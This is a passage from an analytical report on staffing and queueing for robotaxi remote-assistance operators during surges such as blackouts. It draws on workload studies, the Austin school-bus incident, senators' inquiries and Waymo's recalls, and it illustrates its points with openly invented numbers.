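Researchers often use 70% utilisation, meaning that an operator is busy 70% of the time, as the point above which operators perform worse. The best-known evidence comes from Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had less situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting such a decline.

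This is good evidence that operators perform worse when they are very busy, but weak evidence for the exact figure. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it could not show where between 12 and 16 missiles the decline began. Redirecting a missile also differs from answering a question about a junction. Cummings and Guerlain pointed to similar results for air traffic controllers, which makes a limit somewhere in this range more believable.

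The remote assistance experiment with 34 participants tested mental load more directly. While helping a vehicle, participants listened to a series of digits and said whether each matched the one before it or, in a harder version, the one two places back. With the harder version, they took about 7 seconds longer to help the vehicle than with the easier one, and they rated their own situation awareness lower. The harder version had no significant effect on how quickly they accepted alerts, so a company that monitors only how fast its operators accept alerts could miss these effects.

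Surprisingly, the harder digit task did not slow participants by a statistically significant margin compared with no digit task. They always did the trials without digits first, so practice may have hidden part of the effect.

If the 70% limit is roughly right, large companies save less by pooling operators than queueing theory suggests. The 700 operators calculated earlier for an offered load of 667 could answer most requests without a wait, but they would be busy 95% of the time. Keeping utilisation at 70% would take about 950 operators, with the extra 250 needed mainly to allow breaks rather than to shorten the queue.

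Companies could also monitor operators for signs of strain. In *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha and Valerio found that heart rate changed with the frequency of tasks, and the skin's electrical response changed with their complexity. They suggest using such signals to decide when an operator needs support.

Very low workloads can also hurt performance, because operators get distracted. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, so distracted operators can still perform well if they look back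 often enough.

Alerts should make this less serious for robotaxi operators, who don't have to spot trouble themselves. Still, a company that staffs for a blackout will have bored operators on most days. If the invented fleet employed the 70 operators it needs in a blackout, they would be busy about 10% of the time on an ordinary evening.

The only public hint of an individual operator's workload at Waymo comes from a 2021 Reuters report, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites in a letter to the company. In the report, an anonymous former remote operator said he had to intervene around 30 times a day. If each intervention took 30 seconds, that would be 15 minutes of work per shift.

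### Several requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a sudden rush of requests. Its 23 participants guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. One to four vehicles requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. In different rounds, participants chose from paths the vehicle proposed, set waypoints or drew a path with the mouse.

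When participants had more requests, they missed more of them and left vehicles standing longer. Their workload rating rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. Drawing paths was the worst method, and its disadvantage grew with the number of vehicles. Choosing from proposed paths worked best, which supports letting operators approve a vehicle's plan, as Motional and May Mobility do.

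Guidance for each vehicle got only slightly worse with more requests. One measure of how far the vehicles strayed from the middle of a lane, divided by the number of vehicles, rose from 168 with one request to 171 with four. A second measure, averaged over the vehicles, was 25% worse with four requests. So the participants mostly coped with the pressure by leaving vehicles unattended rather than by guiding them carelessly.

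Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests at a time may be appropriate, and say that participants were most satisfied with two. The satisfaction claim appears to be a mistake, because lower scores are better on their scale and two requests scored 0.47, compared with −0.86 for one.

A participant in the experiment who neglected a vehicle could see it standing there, but an operator who answers a yes-or-no question too quickly may never find out that the answer was wrong. The second case is more worrying, and none of these experiments measured how often people answer confirmation requests wrongly as the queue grows. Managers who judge operators mainly by speed would encourage such errors.

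### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer by a remote operator involved a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside that met a school bus in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026. The NTSB describes the encounter in its preliminary report on case HWY26FH007, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo vehicle, coming the other way, stopped correctly. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The vehicle sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

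All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case shows a gap in this check. A vehicle can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it asks an operator a question because its sensor data is unclear, it has much less evidence for judging whether the answer is wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the vehicle's confidence. Suppose its software puts the chance of an active school bus at 60%, and operators answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to

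$$\frac{0.6\times0.02}{0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.98}\approx 3\%$$

An engineer might let the vehicle proceed at a 3% chance, though that is still a high risk for a bus full of children. If the software had initially been 95% confident, the chance after a "No" would still be 28%, and the vehicle should clearly stay put or ask a second operator. The NTSB has not published how confident the software was.

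The vehicle's software was also a weak point, because a vehicle that reliably recognised a school bus with its stop arms out would not have needed the operator's help. Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB later began investigating another Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

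There is no evidence that requests surged that morning or that a heavy workload caused the mistake. The preliminary report does not include how busy the operator was, how many requests were waiting or how long the answer took. The cars driving past the bus may have led the operator to think the bus wasn't picking anyone up, but that is a guess. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

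The operator's mistake seems unlikely to have come from lacking a US driving licence or seeing out-of-date video, both of which Senator Markey's office asked about. The operators without US licences are in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were out when the vehicle requested help and still out when it drove on, so video a fraction of a second old should have shown them, though the picture may have been poor.

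### Network delay

In its report on the seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published how long data takes to travel one way between a vehicle and an operator:

| Company | Average, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
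| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. The senator had asked for the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it. This is more useful than the network delay because it includes the time a request waits in the queue.

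These delays are small for remote assistance. A message to Waymo's operators in the Philippines and back takes half a second, less than 2% of a 30-second answer. Moving those operators to the United States would save 0.2 seconds per request. With 35 of them on duty, that would add the capacity of about a quarter of one operator, even if the operators sat idle while the messages travelled.

Unlike remote assistance, remote driving requires the operator to correct the steering continuously using delayed images. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle travels 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. Markey's office found no research that sets a comparable limit on delay for remote assistance.

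An operator's answer can be out of date when it arrives, mainly because the operator takes time to think. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers about 1 metre during a quarter-second network delay, but about 21 metres while an operator considers the scene for five seconds. Even with a faster network, the vehicle would still need to check the scene again before it moves.

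## Why operators cannot be added as quickly as servers

The hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles needs 10 operators on an ordinary evening and about 70 in a blackout. When a website's traffic jumps this much, its owner usually rents extra servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Autoscaling software starts the servers when the load rises and returns them when it falls. Waymo's software already assigns each request to a free operator, but a company cannot add operators as quickly as servers.

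| | Cloud server | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add one | Usually seconds to minutes | Seconds if idle at a desk, half an hour or more if at home, months if not yet hired |
| Smallest unit | One server for a few minutes | One person for several hours |
| Cost when idle | Nothing once the customer returns it | A full wage |
| Sharing | The provider rents the same machines to many customers | Each company trains operators on its own tools |
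| Quality of a new one | Same as the others | Slower at first, and probably wrong more often |

Servers are harder to add than the table suggests. The software takes time to detect a rising load, a new server has to load its programs before it can do any work, and providers limit how many servers a customer may run. Providers can also run out of servers. If a data centre fails, its customers may all try to move to another, which may not have room for all of them. Customers who can't accept that risk reserve servers in advance and pay for them whether or not they use them, much as a robotaxi company pays for idle operators.

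The bigger difference between servers and operators is in how they are shared. A cloud provider can keep spare servers cheaply because its customers' busy hours rarely coincide and one server can serve any of them. None of the seven autonomous vehicle companies that replied to Senator Markey mentions borrowing operators from another company.

### From applicant to operator

An applicant at Waymo needs a clean driving record of at least five years and must pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Waymo's letter to the senator then describes training through lectures, shadowing, simulations that replay real events, and supervised time on the live tools. Operators must pass a separate test for each type of request and recertify every six months. One who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they complete remedial training.

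The letters describe training in different ways, and only Motional gives its total length:

| Company | Where operators work | Training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | Courses, shadowing and assisted practice | 12 hours, day or night |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | A course of several days, simulations, then live vehicles on closed and public roads | 7 hours 45 minutes, daytime |
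| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days, including a closed course and on-the-job training | Not published |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Classroom, time behind the wheel and simulated cases | 7.5 hours at the desk |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | A test for each type of request | Typically 9 hours |

If Motional's 60 days are typical, a company that decides to hire after a blackout will have new operators ready about three months later, including the time to find and vet them. That is soon enough to keep up with fleet growth but too late to help with an event that lasts one evening.

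Permits can add to the delay. Nuro, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles, wrote that the California Department of Motor Vehicles reviews all of its California-based operators and adds them to the necessary permits. An engineer in Mountain View would presumably have to go through this process before helping in an emergency.

Operators also need to know the roads. Tesla prefers candidates who have worked in ride-hailing and know the local driving laws, and Zoox gives its operators extra training when its service area expands. The letters don't show how much this helps. Local knowledge probably helps little when an operator is deciding whether a cone closes a lane, and more when the operator has to find a way around a closed street.

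Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to have published enough to calculate vehicles per operator. Its letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential but gives both the number of operators on duty (70) and the fleet size (3,000). May Mobility says only that it employs "a relatively small number" of operators.

Tesla doesn't publish its number of operators either, but Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) put its fleet at only 59 vehicles in three Texas cities in June 2026. If all of them requested help at the same moment, ten operators taking 30 seconds per request could clear the queue in three minutes. Even if a fleet that small gets through a blackout, that doesn't show whether Tesla could staff a large fleet.

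### What sixty spare seats cost

To have 70 operators ready at all times, the hypothetical fleet must staff 60 more seats than it normally needs. Filling those seats all year takes 525,600 hours of work (60 × 8,760). If each employee works 1,800 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, the company needs about 290 more people.

Breaks further increase the number of operators needed. May Mobility's operators take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, and actively work 6 hours 55 minutes of a 7-hour-45-minute shift. At that rate, filling the 60 seats takes about 330 people.

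Suppose the fleet has three blackouts a year, each lasting six hours. The reserve works 60 × 18 = 1,080 hours, which is 0.2% of the hours the company pays for. If an hour costs $35 including overheads (also invented), the reserve costs $18.4 million a year, which is $23,000 per vehicle, or about $17,000 per hour worked. If the company could rent operators the way it rents servers, it would pay for only the 1,080 hours, or about $38,000.

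Taking the vehicles off the road would be much cheaper than the reserve. If each vehicle earns $30 an hour, suspending all 800 for 18 hours costs $432,000 in lost fares, about a fortieth as much. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore prefer to suspend the service. Zoox lists reducing the number of robotaxis among its responses when operators are busy.

A modest reserve of operators can be worth having even for a company that plans to suspend its service, because the vehicles have to get off the street first. If each vehicle needs 12 minutes of driving to reach a parking space and requests help every 6 minutes, the fleet sends 1,600 requests on the way. Ten operators need 80 minutes to answer them, while 20 need 40.

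Public emergency centres also have to staff for bad days. San Francisco's 911 centre received 43% more calls than average on the day of the blackout, according to the city's figures. The same increase in requests would raise the utilisation of the invented fleet's ten operators from 67% to 95%. Vehicles would wait noticeably longer, but the operators could still keep up. The daily total averages out a higher evening peak, but even a doubling would be far below the tenfold increase in the invented blackout.

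A reserve of staff that is generous for a 911 call centre could be far too small for a robotaxi fleet. Most people in a blackout have no reason to call 911, and those who do have different problems. But hundreds of robotaxis run the same software, so if one needs help at a dark traffic signal, many of the others probably will too.

### How much a late reserve helps

Few companies would pay 60 people to sit idle, but they might pay people to be on call. The question is how much damage the queue does before those people reach their desks. The table takes the invented blackout of six hours, starts with 10 operators and adds 60 at once after a delay:

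| When the 60 extra operators start | Total time vehicles spend waiting |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 hours |
| After 5 minutes | About 40 hours |
| After 30 minutes | About 310 hours |
| After 2 hours | About 1,300 hours |
| Never | About 3,950 hours |

Even if reserve operators join after 30 minutes, when about 665 vehicles are waiting, the enlarged team clears the queue in about 11 minutes. The reserve still prevents 92% of the waiting that would occur without it.

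The remaining 8% still matters because it all comes at the beginning, when hundreds of vehicles may be stopped at junctions and fire crews are on their way to the first calls. The calculation also assumes that the new operators work at full speed from their first minute and that the streets are still passable. If stopped vehicles block one another, as they did in San Francisco, clearing the queue will take longer than 11 minutes.

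Letting on-call operators work from home could shorten the delay, but security rules seem to prevent it. Tesla's operators work only from its offices. Waymo restricts access to its centres by badge and bans personal devices on the operations floor. These precautions are sensible because operators can influence where a car goes, but they mean that someone on call probably has to travel to work.

### Where the extra people could come from

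The invented company could call in operators who are off duty. It employs about 49 people to fill ten seats all year. Even if all of them came in, including those asleep or on holiday, it would be 21 short of the 70 it needs. If half of the 39 off-duty operators came in, it would have about 30 operators, and roughly 410 vehicles would be waiting for 7 minutes each. With only the ten on duty, 670 vehicles would be waiting for 33.5 minutes each.

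Overtime helps mainly at the end of a shift, when outgoing operators can stay on as their replacements arrive. In the middle of a shift, everyone on duty is already working. Aurora's 12-hour shifts leave little room for overtime, and Tesla limits its operators to five days in a row. Skipping breaks would add a little capacity, since about 8 of 70 operators are on a short break at any moment under May Mobility's rule. But breaks are meant to prevent fatigue, and tired operators are the most likely to answer wrongly in a blackout.

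Waymo's shift schedule may have made it harder to staff the response to the San Francisco blackout. Its letter gives 5 AM to 2 PM, 1 PM to 10 PM and 9 PM to 6 AM as example shifts, so consecutive shifts overlap by an hour. When requests jumped at 5 PM in San Francisco, it was 6 PM in Arizona, 8 PM in Michigan and 9 AM in the Philippines. If each centre kept those hours in local time, none had overlapping shifts at that moment. The next overlap would have started in Michigan at 6 PM San Francisco time, five minutes after Waymo suspended its service. Waymo also uses staggered shifts, so actual coverage may have been better.

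Supervisors can fill in as operators within minutes because they are already in the building. Motional and Waymo both have supervisors who support operators in real time, but there are few of them. At a hypothetical ratio of one supervisor for every ten operators, a team of 70 operators would gain seven people and lose the people who normally handle its difficult cases.

There are more engineers, but during a blackout they may be needed to find out what is going wrong. They would also have to keep the same certificates current as the operators do. Operators in a permanent reserve at least get some practice. If the invented fleet had 70 operators on duty every evening, each would answer about 11 requests an hour. An engineer who is only called in for blackouts might go months without answering one.

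Aurora has recruited remote operators by retraining some of its test drivers, who hold commercial licences. Cross-training is less promising as a way to add operators during an emergency, because a blackout also creates more work for the staff a company would want to borrow. The team that talks to passengers has more interrupted trips to deal with, and the staff on the hotline for first responders have more calls. Moving them to the vehicles' queue would shorten the wait for vehicles but lengthen it for passengers or first responders.

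At the hearing, the board of supervisors also discussed having Waymo use gig workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled vehicles on the spot, according to The Voice of San Francisco. This comes closer to renting a server, since a delivery company already has many people in the city who take short jobs at little notice. They could help with simple physical tasks, but they would have to get through the same gridlock, and they could not answer requests without Waymo's training.

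### When the blackout reaches the operators

Having several sites helps a company keep operating if one fails. Waymo's software automatically moves work to another centre during an outage, and Zoox says it has several centres so that service can continue during an emergency such as a fire drill. If Waymo's 70 operators were spread evenly over its four centres, losing one centre would leave about 52 operators. At 30 seconds per answer, capacity would fall from 140 requests a minute to about 105.

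Borrowing operators from other centres doesn't help much with a surge of requests if all the centres already share one queue. The operators in Michigan and Arizona were already answering San Francisco's requests, so the only reserve is their spare time. In the invented fleet, ten operators have a load of 6.7, which leaves the equivalent of 3.3 free. To find the 60 extra operators for one blackout, a company would need the spare time of 18 other cities of the same size, all on a quiet evening.

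The same arithmetic applies to a pool shared between companies. Suppose two companies each have 800 vehicles and ten operators. If both serve the city with the blackout, combining their operators changes nothing, because the 20 operators face twice the requests. If the second company's vehicles are all in another city, its spare operators would cut the number of waiting vehicles only from 670 to about 627. The companies would also have to train people on each other's tools, which seems like a lot of work for such a small gain. A pool across dozens of cities could be worthwhile, but only a very large industry could supply enough operators for one.

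If operators work near the vehicles, the same event can disable both their site and the traffic signals. Tesla has operators in Austin, where its robotaxi service began, so a storm there could increase requests for help while reducing the number of people available to answer them. Tesla describes its Palo Alto centre as a backup for this service. Motional and May Mobility each have all their operators at one site. These sites may well have generators and spare network connections, but a long power cut or an evacuation could still leave the vehicles without operators. Motional designed its vehicles to come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection, so an outage at its centre could stop them.

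On-call staff who live in the affected city may also have no power or phone signal at home, and buses and trains may have stopped. A company that wants a dependable reserve should therefore base it far from its vehicles and in more than one region, which supports some of the arrangements that Waymo's critics dislike.

### What Waymo says about surges

In its filing of 30 January 2026, Waymo said it had prepared for the next surge by adding an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This should help a good deal, because the hypothetical fleet's queue grows from 375 vehicles to 540 between the fifth and tenth minutes.

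The filing also describes a round-the-clock team of incident managers with over 100 years of combined public safety experience, and a network of more than 100 specialists available at any hour. These people may improve decisions such as when to suspend the service or whom to call at the city, but it is doubtful that they shorten the queue. Waymo doesn't say that any of them can answer requests from vehicles, and its rules require a certificate for each type of request. If all 100 were certified operators, they would more than double the number of operators on duty.

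At the March hearing, Sam Cooper said that Waymo had also improved its staffing during significant incidents, but he could not give a number when supervisors asked how many people it had added, KQED reported. His colleague Chinmay Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and has "dynamic systems" for increasing the supply of operators.

Jain may have meant software that predicts demand on a normal Friday night and schedules more operators for it. That would be useful, but a forecast based on past demand would not have predicted a substation fire. If the systems already existed in December, they failed to add enough operators in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. If the systems are new, Waymo could say how many operators they can add within 5, 30 and 60 minutes without revealing much about its software.

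Supervisor Bilal Mahmood ended the hearing by calling on Waymo to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". His main evidence was the 53 minutes a dispatcher had spent on hold with Waymo's hotline. Hiring more operators to help vehicles would not necessarily fix that, because Waymo's senior Event Response Team deals with the police. The hotline needs its own reserve staff, or at least people qualified for both jobs.

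### The argument over operators in the Philippines

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's operators work in the Philippines. Senator Markey, a Democrat, called the practice unacceptable. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate it, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

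Tesla (2026), a competitor of Waymo, filed reply comments with the California Public Utilities Commission dated 13 February, nine days after the hearing. According to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, the company argued that operators in the United States know local road rules better, deal with problems more reliably, have better network connections and are less exposed to cyberattacks. It cited the San Francisco blackout as evidence that its approach was more dependable.

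The blackout is poor evidence about where remote operators should work. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* noted that the service Tesla was describing still had human drivers in the cars. A driver who reaches a dark signal crosses when it is safe, without sending a request to anyone. The comparison therefore shows that a driver in the car is a good backup, which nobody disputed, but this backup takes one employee per vehicle, the expense that driverless taxis are meant to remove.

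According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of Waymo's operators hold a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one, so they have not passed an American test on the rules of the road. The office also argued that their centres may be subject to foreign laws instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Motional is the only other company with operators who lack a US licence, and those few operators cannot get one because of a disability.

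Waymo replied that its overseas operators have clean driving records, speak English at an upper-intermediate level or higher and receive training in local American road rules. Contractors run the centres under Waymo's supervision, and the most complex tasks stay in the United States. In its letter, Waymo also criticised "other U.S. and Chinese companies" that use remote driving, where network delay matters more.

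Waymo's defence is convincing on delay but less so on road rules. A licence is a low bar, as Waymo's critics would probably admit, but outsiders cannot easily check Waymo's assurance that its own training is good enough. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The letter does not say whether the auditors compared the answers from different countries.

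At the city's hearing, Mahmood asked Waymo to justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Jain answered that their location had "no implications" for the blackout. He is probably right about the length of the queue, because it depended on how many operators were available and how fast they worked, not on whether they were in Manila or Michigan.

Moving remote operators' work back to the United States could temporarily make a blackout worse. If Waymo had to stop using its overseas operators tomorrow, it would have about 35 left on duty, who could answer about 70 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications. A long transition period would give Waymo time to hire and train replacements.

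Lower wages also make it cheaper to keep operators in reserve. If an hour of work abroad cost a third as much as at home (an invented figure), 60 spare seats would cost $6.1 million a year instead of $18.4 million, and the original budget could pay for three times as many spare operators. Waymo hasn't said that it uses the savings this way, and a company could just as easily keep them.

Waymo would help settle the argument by publishing its own measurements. It scores each operator on correctness and handling time, so it could compare its American and Philippine centres on the same types of request. Similar scores would make the objection about licences much weaker. If the overseas operators are slower or make more mistakes, 70 people on duty can handle less in a blackout than their number suggests.

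## Reducing, grouping and ranking the requests

When extra operators cannot reach their desks in time, a company can still have its vehicles send fewer requests, choose which ones operators answer first, and take vehicles off the road. In the invented blackout used to compare these remedies, 800 vehicles each send a request after 6 minutes of driving, and ten operators together can answer 20 requests a minute. If the company does nothing, 670 vehicles end up waiting for 33.5 minutes each.

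### When a vehicle should ask

Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of the wait:

$$p \times E > w \times T$$

Here *p* is the chance that the vehicle's own decision is wrong, *E* is the cost of the error, *w* is the cost of each second of waiting, and *T* is the expected wait in seconds. Suppose an error costs 10,000 and a second of waiting costs 1. If operators take 10 seconds to answer, the vehicle should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%. If they take 33.5 minutes (2,010 seconds), the vehicle should ask only when its chance of error is above about 20%.

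A vehicle that keeps the 0.1% threshold in a blackout will therefore ask many questions that aren't worth the wait. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks to suit the current size of its fleet, which presumably means fewer of them. But a fleet has to drop most of its questions before the queue gets much shorter:

| Share of questions that vehicles stop sending | Vehicles waiting | Mean wait |
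|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 33.5 minutes |
| Half | 550 | 27.5 minutes |
| Three-quarters | 310 | 15.5 minutes |
| Nine-tenths | Fewer than 1 | 1.6 seconds |

Halving the requests helps little because the operators still answer only 20 a minute, and the vehicles they release soon send another request. The operators keep up only if vehicles drop more than 85% of their requests.

A company could raise the threshold for asking an operator as the wait grows, so that vehicles ask less often when the queue is long. Suppose the chance of error is between 0.1% and 1% for a third of the questions, between 1% and 10% for another third, and above 10% for the rest (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). The queue would then settle at about 400 vehicles waiting 20 minutes each, because a vehicle facing that wait asks only if its chance of error is above 12%.

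That is still a serious jam, and vehicles would be crossing junctions with up to a 12% chance of error. This is partly due to the invented penalties. A penalty equal to 10,000 seconds of waiting, or less than three hours, might suit an error like going out of turn, but hardly one like hitting a cyclist. If the penalty were a million seconds, asking would be justified whenever the chance of error was above 0.2%, even with a 33.5-minute wait, and the vehicles would still send most of their questions.

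A bigger difficulty is that a rising threshold relies most on the vehicle's confidence when that confidence is least reliable. The emergencies that lengthen the wait also make errors more likely. A blackout brings police officers directing traffic, fire engines and pedestrians crossing unlit streets. If it raises the chance of error at a junction from 1% to 25%, the vehicle should ask for help despite a half-hour wait. But software tuned on ordinary evenings may still estimate the chance at 1%, so the vehicle would proceed without asking.

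The mistakes would also add up. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December 2025. If each crossing had a 1% chance of error, far below the 20% threshold, that many crossings would produce about 70 errors.

The rule also needs two corrections in practice. Operators make mistakes too, so *p* should be the amount by which asking an operator lowers the chance of error, not the whole chance. A vehicle also often has options besides crossing or waiting, such as turning off or parking, and these may be better.

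### One answer for many vehicles

Some questions have the same answer for every vehicle in the area. Waymo told the utilities commission in January 2026 that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its vehicles more context and reduces requests about dark signals.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why a mark on a map could make such a difference. Suppose a vehicle fails to see a lit signal once in 1,000 approaches, perhaps because of glare, and that on an ordinary evening one signal in 1,000 has really failed. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it is dark is only about 50%, so asking is sensible. If the vehicle knows that nine out of ten signals in the district have lost power, the chance becomes

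$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times0.001}\approx 99.99\%$$

The remaining chance of error is about one in 9,000, below the threshold even for a 10-second wait, so the vehicle no longer needs to ask an operator whether the signal has failed.

A vehicle may still need to know whether it is safe to go, which no map can show for a whole district. How much marking the region reduces requests depends on whether most of them were about the signals or about whether it was safe to go, and Waymo has described them both ways. A spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that vehicles had stood longer than usual "to confirm the state of the affected intersections", which sounds like a question about the signals. In the January filing, the purpose of a request is to verify that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. In the invented blackout, marking the region leaves 310 vehicles waiting if three-quarters of the requests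 concern only the state of the signal, but eliminates the queue if nine-tenths do.

A more cautious version would share each answer only among vehicles at the same junction. With 200 dark junctions, that takes 200 answers, which ten operators can give in 10 minutes. The company would have to repeat the work whenever conditions changed, but operators would answer only for junctions they had looked at.

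When vehicles share an operator's answer, one error reaches the whole fleet. An operator who marks the wrong district as having dead signals may mislead hundreds of vehicles instead of one. Power also comes back unevenly, so the mark can be out of date on one street and still correct on the next. Vehicles should therefore treat the mark as a hint and obey a visible green or red light over it, and the mark should expire unless someone renews it. Waymo hasn't said who places the marks, how long they last or whether a second person checks them.

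### The recalls of November 2026

When vehicles ask for help less often or share answers, they make more decisions on their own. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, over situations in which its vehicles made poor decisions. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

The recall over manually controlled junctions, number 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, the vehicle stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the vehicle. The junction looked clear, so the vehicle rolled forward and collided with another that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out updated software in mid-September and, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo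 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, finished on 6 November.

The vehicle had interpreted the officer's signal correctly and then acted as if the instruction had lapsed. An operator who rewound the video would have seen the signal. But the case is hard for any rule about when to ask, because a vehicle that detects a clear junction calculates a low chance of error, which would not trigger a question. The press accounts don't mention whether the vehicle sent one.

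Blackouts also create this situation. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions on 20 December. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly a social activity, and that people create order when the lights are out by nodding and waving each other through. Even if a vehicle detects a dead signal with certainty, it can still misread the gestures of someone standing beneath it.

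The other recall, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. In a separate episode, a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its vehicles were still off freeways at the end of November because it had no software remedy.

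Waymo had already tried to fix a similar defect. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes 13 incidents in April and May, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these to the vehicle failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, and the eleven new incidents followed in the autumn.

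Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such failures cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. The late-2025 update to Waymo's school-bus software supports his view. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

None of these reports links the recalls to Waymo's changes after the blackout, and a closed freeway lane is a different problem from a dark signal. But the repeated fixes are a reason to want evidence that vehicles now cross dark junctions more decisively than before and just as safely.

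### Noticing the surge

Waymo has added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and an alert like this is easy to build. The invented fleet sends 6.7 requests per half minute on an ordinary evening. If the threshold is 20 requests per half minute, the alert will go off by chance about once every two weeks. In the blackout, it will go off within 9 seconds, because 20 requests will have arrived by then.

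But an alert shortens the queue only if someone responds by marking the region, calling in staff or starting to park vehicles, and that person needs the authority to do so without a long discussion. Waymo hasn't said how much of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension in San Francisco it spent noticing the problem and how much it spent deciding what to do.

An alert on sudden increases could also miss a gradual one, because requests might double every half hour without any minute looking unusual compared with the one before. An alert based on a fixed limit, such as operators being busy for more than 80% of the last five minutes, avoids this problem, but by then little reserve capacity is left.

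Counting dark traffic signals would give an earlier warning than counting requests. Waymo's vehicles detected the first failed signals about five hours before the requests jumped. Smart Cities Dive reported that the utility, PG&E, told customers a significant outage began at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later. A company that tracked how many of its vehicles were encountering dark signals could have estimated, well before 5 PM, how many requests they might send if conditions got worse.

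### Which vehicle to help first

Ranking requests can change which vehicles wait in the queue, but it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose one request in twenty comes from a vehicle on a street that an ambulance or fire engine needs. If operators always take these requests first, those vehicles wait about 3 seconds, because one of the ten operators becomes free that often. The others wait about 35 minutes instead of 33.5. This is probably the best remedy for the city, since it addresses the most serious harm and adds little to the other waits.

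After requests that affect emergency routes, operators should answer those from vehicles that are blocking others. This is the kind of ordering Smith had in mind. If one robotaxi is holding up four others, answering its request may free all five.

Queueing theory has a simple rule for combining urgency with effort. For each request, divide the cost of a minute's wait by the time the answer will take, and start with the highest result. With invented costs:

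| Vehicle | Cost per minute of waiting | Answer time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an ambulance route and needs a new path | 50 | 2 minutes | 25 |
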